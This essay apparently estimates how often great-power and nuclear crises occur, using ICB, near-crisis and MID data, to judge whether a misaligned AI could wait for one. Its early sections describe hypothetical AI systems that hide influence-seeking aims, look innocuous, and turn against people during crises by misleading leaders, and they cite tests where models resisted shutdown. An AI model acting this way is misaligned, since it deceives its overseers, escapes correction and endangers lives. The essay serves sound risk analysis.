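# How often severe interstate crises arise, and whether a misaligned AI system could wait for one

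## The question and the terms it needs

In the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data, a catalogue researchers use to count crises, an international crisis is a rise in hostile interaction between states that makes military hostilities more likely and destabilises their relationship. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the best-known crisis between nuclear powers, and the best-known one to end in a general war is the crisis that followed the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in 1914.

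States get into crises and wars for ordinary reasons that don't depend on computers. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, which draws on the political scientist James Fearon, lists several. Two governments may disagree about which is stronger, or they may quarrel over something they cannot divide, though Fearon thinks this second cause matters less. A leader's interests may differ from the country's, and people make mistakes, especially under stress.

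A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. Some researchers fear that such a system could cause a catastrophe, such as a war between major powers, while its operators still believed it was working properly.

Sceptics find this implausible, chiefly because it takes a great many people to start a war. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the end of a complex process involving many interdependent systems. That process may take only minutes if a state plans to launch on warning of an attack, but in other scenarios leaders have days or weeks. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest article in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine. US law calls for a human in the loop, and Joe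 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. The article puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not give away the largest decision of their lives. One study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none that concerned nuclear decisions.

These are good arguments against a machine that can launch weapons itself, but they are weaker against a hidden system that would work through people who believe they are deciding for themselves. RAND, a US policy research organisation, pointed out in 2018 that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise humans on escalation. The sceptic can answer that an adviser has to convince a leader, the leader's staff and probably some allies, all of whom have other sources of information and, in peacetime, time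 to consult them.

The usual reply accepts most of this but points out that crises happen anyway. During one, the governments are already hostile, on alert and short of time, so a misaligned system would only need to add to the existing danger. An article in War on the Rocks warns that errors can spread undetected through complex systems and raise the risk of escalation whether or not humans stay in the loop. A guest article in AI Frontiers similarly concedes that AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms racing, miscalculation and speed. Manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, for example, could cut the time for verifying an attack and weighing a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

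Both concessions concern honest errors and human misuse of tools. They make it credible that a crisis is sensitive to bad information, but they provide no evidence about misaligned systems and no estimate of how much harm such a system could add. The number of checks doesn't settle the matter in the sceptic's favour either, because redundant protections help only to the extent that they don't fail together, as Dung and Mai (2025) argue about techniques for aligning AI.

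The dispute also concerns a smaller harm than human extinction. A RAND scientist, writing in Scientific American, described a project that started from the hypothesis that AI cannot conclusively threaten extinction, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Even if that hypothesis is right, a misaligned system could still help cause a nuclear war.

### Starting a crisis, worsening one, and failing by chance

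Much of the disagreement comes from confusing starting a crisis with worsening one. An AI system would start a crisis if it caused a confrontation that the states would not otherwise have had, and worsen one if it raised the chance that a confrontation already under way would end in serious violence. The sceptic's point about people and checks applies mostly to starting a crisis. The reply concerns worsening one, and it succeeds only if the checks that remain during a crisis are easier to get past than the full set in peacetime, which is an empirical question.

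The difference between starting a crisis and interfering in one also affects how far a war can be attributed to the AI. If a system starts a crisis that ends in war, that war would not have happened then without the system, but if it only interferes in an existing crisis, the war might have happened anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 crises of some kind lead to war without interference, and 13 of every 100 do when a system interferes. Interference then accounts for 3 of the 13 wars. Attributing all 13 to the AI would overstate its effect more than fourfold, while attributing none to it because crises are dangerous anyway would miss the effect.

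A system can also fail by accident during a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) names the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions. A model trained on data from quiet years will face unfamiliar inputs in a crisis, when errors are most dangerous. Older, simpler systems have also failed at such times. In 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported an American missile attack that was not happening. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would be much larger and chose not to recommend retaliation, as Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts. In 2003, the US Patriot missile-defence system shot down several friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop. These cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that having a person in the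 loop is not always enough to prevent harm.

The historical record of crises includes chance failures such as the 1983 false alarm, so an escalation rate drawn from that record already reflects their effect. New AI tools will introduce errors that the record does not contain, and these would make crises more dangerous even if every AI system were perfectly aligned. The estimate of how crises turn out without interference from a misaligned system should therefore be revised to include these errors. Attributing them to such a system would be an easy mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that governments may mistake a system failure for an adversary's hostile act, and an investigator looking for a misaligned system could similarly mistake an accident for a deliberate act.

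### Christiano's suggestion about timing

*What failure looks like*, a post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), is the best-known statement of the idea that an AI catastrophe might coincide with a conflict between states. Its second half describes a hypothetical society that has automated much of its economy, law enforcement and armed forces. During training, some of the AI systems acquired a tendency to expand their own influence. Training does not remove this tendency, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first these systems make themselves useful while "looking as innocuous as possible". Occasionally one fails badly and people deal with it. If people are good at stopping the small failures, they may never get a medium-sized one to warn them.

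On this account, society would eventually be unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. The incentives of the influence-seeking systems then change, and they stop behaving as intended. Christiano writes that an "unrecoverable catastrophe would probably occur during some period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Such a period would be the first moment at which recovery is impossible, and it would also produce local shocks that could set the catastrophe off. A few systems malfunction in response to a shock and make it larger. This moves other systems further from the conditions they learned in, so they begin to fail too, and frightened people cause further failures.

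The first reason can be pictured as a line showing society's capacity to recover from a mass failure of its machines. The line falls slowly as automation spreads, and dips sharply whenever there is a war or a disaster. If the dips are frequent enough compared with the speed of the slow decline, the line will first reach zero during one of them. But if crises came once in five years on average, and society went from safe to unsafe within a single year, then about four times in five that year would contain no new crisis and the line would reach zero outside a dip. Christiano gives no figures for either rate, so his "probably" rests on an unquantified judgement.

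He claimed less than people sometimes read into the passage. He listed conflict alongside natural disasters as an outside event, and the catastrophe he described is the loss of control over automated systems. He did not predict that AI would start a war, or describe a system that chooses an international crisis and waits for it. His systems turn against people once recovery has become impossible, and much of the cascade is ordinary malfunction, so the passage includes both deliberate harm and accidental failure. He also assumed that AI would be broadly deployed, which he thought less likely the faster AI progressed. And he warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

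Christiano narrowed the claim further in the comments under the post. His median outcome was one in which people solve the alignment problem well enough to avoid catastrophe; the post describes what happens if they do not. He counted war among the "exacerbating factors" that he wanted readers to distinguish from the basic risk. He also expected failure to come soon after it became possible, well before an army of machines could defeat a united humanity, and he worried that talk of such armies made unity and stability "seem like a solution rather than a stopgap". Carl Shulman, another commenter, agreed that a rogue AI could act earlier because humanity is not united in practice. On this view, peace between states delays catastrophe without solving the alignment problem.

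### Patience, windows and base rates

A window is a period when a crisis that meets the chosen definition is under way. The definition might require a great power on each side, or a nuclear-armed state on each side, and it has to be chosen before crises are counted. A patient system is a misaligned system that is assumed to behave acceptably until a window opens. "Patient" describes the system's conduct, not any experience it may have.

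Assuming that a system would be patient is demanding, because its aims would have to stay the same throughout the wait and it would have to recognise an opportunity when one arose. Whether AI systems will have hidden aims at all is contested. The Federation of American Scientists cites controlled demonstrations in which models chose harmful intermediate steps, including resistance to shutdown, but also cites critics who object that artificial test conditions may have prompted the behaviour. Resisting shutdown in a test is also quite different from waiting years for a crisis between two governments. The length of the wait still matters to a reader who thinks patient systems are likely, while one who thinks them impossible can set their probability at zero and disregard the rest of the estimate.

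That calls for a base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of comparable cases, before one considers the details of the case at hand. Suppose a researcher finds ten qualifying crises in fifty years, two of which led to heavy fighting. (These numbers are invented too.) The base rate of crises is 0.2 a year, or one every five years on average, and the base rate of escalation is 0.2 per crisis. The figures match by coincidence but measure different things, so an estimator who writes down "0.2" without its unit is likely to misuse it later.

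If each of the ten crises lasted two months and none overlapped, a window was open for 20 of the 600 months, or about 3% of the time. A system that could act only on one randomly chosen day would have a 3% chance of acting during a window. A system that could wait would usually reach one within some years, provided it still existed by then.

### The four quantities

An answer to the question in the title needs four quantities.

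1. How often windows open. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of qualifying crises that begin per year. Its companion is the crisis share, f, the fraction of time during which at least one such crisis is under way.
2. How often crises escalate unaided. The unaided escalation probability, p0, is the chance that a qualifying crisis reaches a stated level of violence with no AI interference.
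3. What interference could add. If p1 is the same chance when an AI system interferes, the effect of the interference is p1 minus p0. Counting past crises can give an estimate of λ and of p0, but it cannot give p1, which has to come from argument and analogy. This is the softest of the four.
4. How long a system could last. The exit rate, μ, is the yearly rate at which a hidden system loses its chance to act, through replacement, retraining, detection or loss of access. If developers replaced their systems about once a year and windows opened once in five, most patient systems would be gone before they saw one.

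All four have to use the same definition of a crisis. A loose definition includes many minor confrontations, which raises λ and lowers p0. A strict one does the reverse. Suppose the loose definition gives two crises a year, of which 1 in 100 becomes a war, and the strict one gives one crisis every five years, of which 1 in 10 becomes a war. Each implies 0.02 wars a year, or one every fifty years. Combining the frequency from the loose definition with the escalation rate from the strict one gives 0.2 wars a year, which is ten times too many, even if both figures come from reliable sources.

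## What the crisis datasets count

Political scientists have kept lists of crises for decades, so an estimator rarely has to build one from scratch. The most useful list for this purpose comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld founded in 1975. According to the project's *Project Info*, researchers at the time had little systematic knowledge of crises outside Europe, crises in weak states, or how Soviet leaders perceived their own crises. The current release, version 16, covers 1918 to 2021, and the project gives its totals as 512 international crises, 1,131 crisis actors and 1,000 crisis dyads.

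Dividing those totals by the 104 years of coverage gives about 4.9, 10.9 and 9.6 a year. Only the first is a rate of crises, and using the second by mistake would more than double the estimated arrival rate.

### How ICB decides that a crisis exists

ICB's coders count a state as a crisis actor when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. According to *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019), an international crisis begins when at least one state's leaders perceive all three conditions, and it ends when no state's leaders still perceive all three. The confrontation must also destabilise the states' relationship and challenge the structure of an international system, which may be a regional one.

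The trigger is the event that brings the first actor's leaders to this view. The data's codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2003), lists nine kinds of trigger, most of them non-violent. A Chinese ambush on the Ussuri River triggered a crisis for the Soviet Union on 2 March 1969, but intelligence reports of a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, Cuba, were enough to trigger one for the United States on 16 September 1970. Coders date the trigger to the day leaders perceived it, so a crisis can begin some time after the act that caused it.

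A crisis likewise ends when the last actor perceives that threat, time pressure and the probability of hostilities are declining towards their usual level, whether or not anyone has signed an agreement. On 10 April 1973 Israel put its forces on full alert because it expected an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the crisis subsided in late June after about eleven weeks without violence. Egypt and Syria did attack in October, but ICB treats that war as a separate crisis, so an estimator who looks only at the first crisis will record a peaceful outcome. Estimators should decide whether to count a war that follows within a few months before they look at the cases.

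Once a war is under way, hostilities are no longer just a prospect, so coders replace the third condition with a perceived adverse change in the military balance. They call these cases intra-war crises and include only turning points, such as the Soviet defeat of the German army at Stalingrad. These cases are among the 512, but they matter less to someone asking how often peace breaks down, so a count of windows should normally leave them out.

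### One crisis, three counts

The Cuban Missile Crisis counts as one international crisis, three crisis actors or two crisis dyads, depending on the unit. ICB treats it as a single crisis and codes the Soviet Union, the United States and Cuba as crisis actors. Two states form a crisis dyad if both belong to the interstate system, at least one meets all the conditions for a crisis actor, and at least one has directed a hostile action against the other. The United States forms one dyad with the Soviet Union and another with Cuba. The Soviet Union and Cuba do not form a dyad because they were allies.

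These differences grow with the size of the confrontation. The crisis that ICB calls Entry into World War II has 21 actors, while the Kaunas Trials crisis of 1935, in which Germany closed its border with Lithuania, has one. A rate based on actors therefore gives the first crisis 21 times the weight of the second. The project's dyadic file has one observation per pair of states per year, so a confrontation that runs past the new year takes up two rows and can be counted twice.

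The crisis is the right unit for the arrival rate, since each crisis opens one window however many states are in it. The dyads show who opposed whom, which an estimator needs to know before calling a crisis a great-power crisis. The actor file records what each government had and feared. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) divides its survey of research on the data along similar lines, with separate chapters on systems, dyads and states.

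### The variables that matter here

The complete files have more than 200 variables, of which an estimator needs perhaps ten. The values below come from the 2003 codebook. Anyone using the current files, Version 16, should check these values against that version's 2025 codebook.

| Variable, with its name in the file | Coded values |
|---|---|
| Great-power involvement, 1918–45 (GPINV) | 1 = later case; 2 = low or no involvement; 3 = one or more powers highly involved; 4 or 5 = one or two powers are crisis actors; 6 or 7 = more than two are |
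| US and Soviet or Russian involvement, after 1945 (POWINV) | 1 = earlier case; 2 = both low or none; 3 = one high, the other low or none; 4 = one a crisis actor, the other low or none; 5 = both high; 6 = one a crisis actor, the other high; 7 = both crisis actors |
| Nuclear capability of each actor (NUCLEAR) | 1 = none foreseeable; 2 = possible within five years; 3 = weapons and delivery means, but no second-strike capability; 4 = second-strike capability |
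| Gravity of threat (GRAVCR, or GRAVTY for each actor) | 0 = economic; 1 = limited military; 2 = political; 3 = territorial; 4 = to influence; 5 = of grave damage; 6 = to existence; 7 = other |
| Violence (VIOL) | 1 = none; 2 = minor clashes; 3 = serious clashes; 4 = full-scale war |
| Timing of violence (TIMVIO) | 1 = none; 2 = before the crisis; 3 = violence triggered the crisis; 4 = after the crisis began |
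| Intra-war crisis (IWCMB) | 1 = no; 2 = start of a war, which is not an intra-war crisis; 3 to 10 = types of intra-war crisis |
| Duration (BREXIT) | Days from the first actor's trigger to the last actor's termination |

Neither involvement variable gives a count of great-power crises. GPINV covers seven powers and stops in 1945. POWINV covers only the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, so it records the Ussuri River fighting between the Soviet Union and China as a crisis for only one of the powers it tracks. Even a POWINV value of 7 shows only that both powers were crisis actors, and they might have been on the same side. The actor file's variable for power status (POWSTA) doesn't solve the problem, because in regional crises coders ranked states within their own region, where a "great power" may be only the strongest country. Anyone estimating the frequency of great-power crises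 has to supply a list of great powers and match it against the actors and dyads by hand.

The nuclear variable is better. The United States and the Soviet Union have a 4 in 1962, which means a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. China has a 3 in 1969, which means nuclear weapons without that capability. India has a 2 in 1971, three years before its first nuclear test, so a filter that keeps every value above 1 will include states with no nuclear weapons. A crisis counts as nuclear only if both sides have a 3 or a 4. But the dataset codes only crisis actors. If one nuclear-armed government perceives a crisis and its nuclear-armed opponent does not, the opponent has no row in the file, and a search for crises with two nuclear-armed actors will miss the case.

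The system-level code for gravity of threat records the gravest threat that any actor in the crisis perceived, so it can overstate the threat that other actors perceived. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, Taiwan perceived a threat of grave damage, but leaders in Washington did not necessarily fear the same for the United States. The code for each actor is therefore the right one for questions about wars between major powers. Averages of the codes are meaningless in both the system-level and actor-level files, because a 7 means "other" and is not a graver threat than the lower numbers.

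The violence variable, VIOL, needs the most care because the unaided escalation probability depends on it. VIOL describes the crisis as a whole and does not record when the violence began. French and Vietminh forces had been fighting for seven years when the crisis over Dien Bien Phu started in March 1954, so the violence there cannot be an escalation of that crisis. In the Chinese Eastern Railway crisis of 1929, by contrast, Soviet and Chinese troops first fought on 12 August, about a month after the trigger on 13 July.

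Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 crises meet the chosen definition and 12 of them have a 4 for violence, an apparent escalation rate of 30%. If 5 of the 12 are intra-war crises, and the sample contains no others, they should be removed from both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves 7 of 35, or 20%. Now suppose the estimator removes them by keeping only the cases with a 1 for IWCMB. This also discards every case with a 2, the code for the start of a war, which is the kind of escalation the estimate is supposed to count. If 4 of the 7 have a 2, the result is 3 of 31, or about 10%. The actor file makes this mistake easier because its version of the variable uses 2 for the entry of a major state into an ongoing war, which is an intra-war crisis.

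None of these codes shows whether a crisis that began with a border clash later escalated. Finding that out requires reading the case. The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Welcome to the ICB Data Viewer* leads to a narrative summary of each crisis alongside its main codes, and the few dozen great-power or nuclear cases are few enough that an analyst should read them all.

Calculating the share of days with a crisis under way requires knowing how long each crisis lasted. When coders could not determine the exact day a crisis began or ended, they gave only the month and year, so the recorded lengths of short crises can have large proportional errors. Crises also overlap, so adding up their lengths counts some days twice.

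### Near crises and militarised disputes

ICB's third condition, that leaders perceive a high probability of hostilities, excludes many serious quarrels. Iakhnis and James collected cases that meet only the other conditions, which they call near crises. In these, leaders perceive a threat to basic values and a finite time to respond, but they do not yet expect to fight. The dataset has 86 near crises from December 1918 to the end of 2015, a period for which ICB then had 476 crises.

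To find them, two researchers independently searched news archives for each month. Candidates with enough support among the team went on to a second stage, where they were researched in academic sources. An outside expert judged the most disputed ones. The team eliminated about half of the candidates at the first stage, and only about a quarter of those that reached the second went straight into the dataset.

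ICB classes some well-known Cold War incidents as near crises rather than full crises. These include the Soviet shooting-down of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and the destruction of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in September 1983. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed came on 26 September 1983, within the dates of the flight 007 near crisis. ICB lists Able Archer as a separate crisis, which ended in November with the close of a NATO nuclear exercise. A strict definition of a window, which counts only full crises, would therefore exclude the day of Petrov's false alarm, one of the best-known nuclear close calls.

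The near-crisis data can't be used to estimate base rates. The list includes only near crises that did not become crises, so comparing its 86 cases with the 476 crises doesn't show how often near crises escalate. Iakhnis and James interpret the small total as a sign that the definition selects situations that only narrowly avoided becoming crises, but the search may also have missed some cases. No near crisis on their list began between February 1932 and December 1943. Many disputes of the 1930s did become full crises, but it is hard to believe that there were no near crises in that period.

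Their durations are also unsuitable. The British–Irish border dispute, for example, runs from August 1971 to 1998, so including it would create a window of about 27 years.

The Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data, which the Correlates of War project maintains, record a dispute when one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another, whatever the leaders on either side believe. A patrol boat's seizure of a foreign fishing vessel can count as one, even if neither government expects it to lead to anything. A crisis requires that leaders perceive a serious threat, so most disputes are not crises. Some crises also begin with a nonmilitary event rather than a dispute. In June 1946, for example, a Polish referendum that showed the strength of the Peasant Party triggered a crisis for the Soviet Union.

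The dispute data use their own hostility scale, which rises through threats, displays of force and uses of force to war. Gibler and Miller (2023), who have recoded the data for 1816 to 2014, point out that the original rules place a public declaration of war near the top of the "use of force" level, so a state that declares war but never fires a shot counts as having used force. They have also published lists of disputes they would change, merge or drop, and of some for which they could find no evidence, so any total should be given with the version of the data it comes from.

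| Dataset | What a case requires | Latest coverage | Total | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICB, version 16 | Leaders of at least one state perceive a threat, limited time and a high probability of hostilities | 1918–2021 | 512 crises | How often windows open, how long they last and how they end |
| Near crises | Leaders perceive a threat and limited time only, and no crisis follows | 1918–2015 | 86 near crises | Where crises come from; testing a looser definition |
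| MID | One state threatens, displays or uses force against another | 1816–2014 | More than 2,000 disputes | Long-run military friction, including the years before 1918 |

ICB is the most suitable dataset for judging whether a misaligned AI system could wait for a crisis. The argument for waiting depends on leaders feeling threatened and short of time, and ICB includes both conditions in its definition of a crisis. A minor incident, such as the seizure of a trawler, would be unlikely to create them.

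The one serious drawback of using ICB is that it omits the crisis of July 1914. It begins after the First World War because evidence of what leaders perceived is much easier to find from then on. The dispute data do cover 1914, but anyone who uses disputes up to 1917 and crises afterwards will see a sharp fall in the rate that comes only from switching datasets.

### Where the errors come in

ICB's coders work out what leaders perceived from their diaries, memoirs and speeches. The quality of this evidence varies, because some governments never open their archives and a leader's memoir may exaggerate a danger that the leader claims to have overcome. Iakhnis and James report very high agreement among ICB coders. This suggests that the coders apply the rules consistently, but coders who read the same misleading memoir will reach the same wrong answer. Recent crises are the most likely to be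 miscoded, because their documents are released last.

A crisis that two governments keep secret will not appear in the datasets until someone reveals it. Crises that end in heavy fighting are very hard to hide, so the missing cases are mostly peaceful, and their absence makes the estimated arrival rate too low and the estimated escalation probability too high. In the earlier example, there were ten crises in fifty years, two of which led to heavy fighting. If there were also five secret crises that ended quietly, the true arrival rate is 0.3 a year instead of 0.2, and the true escalation probability is about 13% instead of 20%. The number of wars per year is the same either way, but the higher arrival rate shortens the expected wait for a window, which makes it more likely that a hidden system would still exist when one opened.

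In a one-sided crisis, one state perceives a crisis because of something its adversary has said or done, while the adversary perceives none. The project notes that Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 of these between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the crises then recorded, and found that states behave significantly differently in them. An estimator who requires a crisis actor on each side will exclude them all, while one who requires only an adversary on each side will include them and should expect their outcomes to differ from the rest. Either rule is defensible if applied consistently.

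Long confrontations are harder to count because coders must decide where one crisis ends and the next begins. ICB divides Indonesia's struggle for independence from the Netherlands into three crises between 1945 and 1949. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld 2007), a later release of the data, left the Iranian and North Korean nuclear confrontations pending, noting that each "probably includes several crises". The decision matters most in small samples. Suppose there were five great-power crises in fifty years and the longest ended in war. The arrival rate is then 0.1 a year and the escalation probability is 20%. If coders split the longest crisis into three, with the war in the last part, there are seven crises, the arrival rate is 0.14 a year and the escalation probability is about 14%. The crisis share barely changes, because the same days still count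 as crisis days. ICB also assigns cases to protracted conflicts (39 in version 16), so an estimator can see which crises belong to the same conflict and calculate the rate with them counted separately or together.

Finally, the past changes between releases.

| Release | Coverage | Crises | Crisis actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1918–2001 | 434 | 956 |
| 2007 | 1918–2004 | 445 | 979 |
| Version 11 | 1918–2013 | 470 | 1,036 |
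| Version 15 | 1918–2019 | 496 | 1,100 |
| Version 16 | 1918–2021 | 512 | 1,131 |

The difference in case counts between two versions of the dataset isn't necessarily the number of new crises, because a new version can also add older cases. Version 16 has 16 more crises than version 15 and covers two more years, which would suggest eight crises a year in 2020 and 2021, well above the long-run average of about five. But version 16 also came with a systematic review of earlier cases, so some of the 16 may date from before 2020. Readers can use the release notes and trigger dates to tell which are new. The International Crisis Behavior Project made similar corrections in version 11. With the 2003 release, Brecher and Wilkenfeld warned that revisions would sometimes substantially change the coding of individual cases, and they advised users to delete older copies. Such changes hardly affect an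 average over 500 crises, but in a list of ten nuclear crises, recoding one from serious clashes to full-scale war raises the escalation probability by ten percentage points.

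## Counting great-power and nuclear crises through 2021

The ICB data contain 512 crises from 1918 to 2021, or about 4.9 a year. These involve states of every size and disputes of every kind, so each of the Cod Wars of 1973 and 1975, fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland, counts the same as the Cuban Missile Crisis. A count relevant to war between major powers has to exclude most of these crises, and the resulting rate depends heavily on the rules for excluding them.

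### The overall rate since 1918

Each new release of the data covers more years, so subtracting one total from the next gives a rough count of the crises in the added years. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's *Preface to the E-book* gives 412 crises for 1918–1994 and 487 for 1918–2017. CPASS's *International Crisis Behavior*, the web page of a research group that works with ICB's case narratives, gives 476 for the release ending in 2015. These figures and the totals from other releases produce the following series.

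| Years | Crises added | Crises per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1994 | 412 | 5.4 |
| 1995–2001 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 2002–2004 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 2005–2007 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2008–2013 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 2014–2015 | 6 | 3.0 |
| 2016–2017 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 2018–2019 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2020–2021 | 16 | 8.0 |

Among the later figures, only Brecher and Wilkenfeld's 22 for 1995–2001 and the International Crisis Behavior Project's 15 for 2008–2013 are direct counts of new cases. The others are net changes, which also reflect revisions to the data on earlier crises, and the one in the last row is the least reliable.

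The data include 64 crises from 1995 through 2015, or about 3 a year, and 20 from 2016 through 2019, or 5 a year. Including the doubtful final row would raise the later average further. Some of that increase may be real, but by then the project had new directors, and graduate students at Duke University were producing annual updates. Coders who review one year at a time may notice small crises that their predecessors, who worked through several years at once, would have missed.

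A comparison with the Cold War requires the number of crises from 1963 to 1994. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) counts 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. The release that ends in 2019 has 496 crises, so 196 began before 1963. Subtracting those from the 412 crises up to 1994 leaves 216 for the 32 years from 1963 to 1994.

| Period | Crises | Crises per year |
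|---|---|---|
| 1918–1962 | 196 | 4.4 |
| 1963–1994 | 216 | 6.8 |
| 1995–2019 | 84 | 3.4 |

Crises of all kinds were therefore about twice as frequent in the later Cold War as in the quarter-century that followed. The dividing line falls three years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and revisions may have moved a few cases from one period to another, but dozens would have to move to close the gap.

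*One hundred years of international crises, 1918-2018* (Wilkenfeld and Quinn, 2023) describes the yearly rate of interstate conflicts and crises as relatively steady, in contrast to conflicts within states, which have become more frequent since 1945. That fits the figures above if "steady" means that the rate has no lasting trend. But the description would mislead someone forecasting the next five years, for whom 3.4 crises a year is very different from 6.8.

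*A Century of International Crisis Behavior*, the project's own volume, is the fullest survey of these patterns. In it, Wilkenfeld and colleagues bring together the work of 37 researchers. An estimator should check the subtractions above against the second chapter, by Beardsley and Wilkenfeld, which covers historical and emerging trends. Another chapter, by Arslan and Gleditsch, covers the clustering and contagion of crises. Clustering makes any single average less reliable, because the quiet periods between clusters are longer than the average suggests.

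### Narrowing the list

The next table narrows the count one condition at a time. The nuclear-crisis figures start from political scientist Matthew Kroenig's list in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). The great-power figure is a hand count that adds a few earlier cases to that list.

| Condition | Count | Years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crisis | 512 | 1918–2021 | 4.9 |
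| At least one great power involved | No count found | – | – |
| Great powers on both sides | At least 18 | 1946–2001 | 0.32 |
| At least one nuclear-armed state involved | No count found | – | – |
| Nuclear-armed states on both sides | 20 | 1949–2001 | 0.38 |
| The same, with candidates after 2001 | 20 to 26 | 1949–2021 | 0.27 to 0.36 |
| The same, with a threat of grave damage or to existence | No count found | – | – |
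| Nuclear-armed states on both sides, and serious violence by anyone | At least 9 | 1949–2001 | 0.17 |
| Nuclear-armed opponents fighting each other | At least 3 | 1949–2001 | 0.06 |

With each release, the project publishes total counts of crises, actors, dyads and protracted conflicts, but it does not count great powers or nuclear-armed states separately. Anyone making an estimate can use the data files to fill the three gaps. The two figures for violence are based on the history of each case, and ICB's own violence codes may differ.

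### Great powers

The Correlates of War project's widely used list of great powers changes over time. Germany is absent between 1918 and 1925, China joins in 1950, and Germany and Japan return in 1991. On that list, the Rhenish Rebellion crisis of 1920, between France and Germany, had a great power on only one side.

Great-power involvement is a very loose condition. In Brecher and Wilkenfeld's codebook, low involvement includes verbal, political and economic acts, so it can include peacemaking. For example, the United States helped to mediate the Postage Stamp crisis of 1937 between Nicaragua and Honduras, which prevented fighting. The variable for 1918–1945 also combines low involvement with no involvement, so the broadest count it allows covers crises in which a great power was either highly involved or a crisis actor. Even high involvement does not necessarily mean that great powers opposed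 each other. British, French and Italian warships went to the area during the Saudi–Yemen War of 1933–34, and their arrival halted a Saudi advance.

Requiring a great power on each side removes such cases. It should be enough for one great power to be a crisis actor and the other to be its adversary, because requiring both to be crisis actors would remove too many crises. For example, when Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, ICB coded Britain and France as crisis actors but Germany only as highly involved.

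The count of at least 18 uses the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as the great powers, with communist China included from 1950. Fifteen of the cases come from Kroenig's list. The other three are the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49 and the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, in which the United States faced China. Kroenig had no reason to include these, because the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949 and China in 1964. The 18 cases give a rate of 0.32 a year for 1946–2001. The true rate is probably higher, since a full search of the files would find other early Cold War cases, such as the confrontation over the Turkish Straits in 1946.

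### Nuclear-armed states

A crisis can involve a nuclear-armed state and still carry little risk of nuclear war. Britain had nuclear weapons during the Cod Wars, but nobody expected it to use them against Iceland. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were crisis actors in many regional disputes of this sort, so counting every crisis with at least one nuclear-armed state would produce a far higher rate than counting only those with nuclear weapons on both sides.

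A dispute over nuclear weapons can also cause a crisis before both sides have them. In October 2002 an American delegation accused North Korea of acquiring the technology to make nuclear weapons, and North Korea admitted it the next day. According to Beardsley and colleagues, the accusation triggered a crisis for North Korea and the admission triggered one for the United States. North Korea did not test a weapon until 2006, so a count of nuclear crises that requires working weapons on both sides should leave this case out.

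Alliances also make it harder to decide whether a crisis had nuclear-armed states on both sides. In November 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian fighter that had briefly entered its airspace. Turkey has no nuclear weapons, but it belongs to NATO, which has three nuclear-armed members. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, China had no nuclear weapons but was backed by the Soviet Union, which had them. Both crises qualify if a nuclear-armed ally counts. The counts here include a nuclear-armed state only if it was itself a party to the confrontation, because that rule is easier to apply consistently.

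Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, although states with weapons programmes were more prone to them. If that is right, acquiring nuclear weapons does not make crises between two hostile states rarer, and each new pair of nuclear-armed rivals adds to the worldwide rate of crises between nuclear-armed states. The number of possible pairs has risen from one in 1949, between the United States and the Soviet Union, to 36 among today's nine nuclear-armed states. Most of those pairs have never had a crisis, so the rate depends more on which states have the weapons than on how many do.

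### Kroenig's 52 dyads

Kroenig studied whether the state with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win a crisis. He took the crises in the ICB data from 1945 to 2001 and kept those in which nuclear-armed states faced each other, whether or not anyone threatened to use nuclear weapons. His dataset has 52 crisis dyads, which other writers sometimes report as the number of crises. Because he was studying who won, each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each state's point of view, so the 52 entries represent 26 pairs. These pairs come from 20 separate crises, since several crises had more than one pair. The Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 had three, because the United States, Britain and France each faced the Soviet Union.

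| Main nuclear-armed opponents | Crises | Number |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union | Korean War (1950), Suez (1956), Berlin deadline (1958), Berlin Wall (1961), Cuban missiles (1962), Congo (1964), Six-Day War (1967), Cienfuegos (1970), Yom Kippur War (1973), Angola (1975), Afghanistan (1979), Able Archer (1983), Nicaragua (1984) | 13 |
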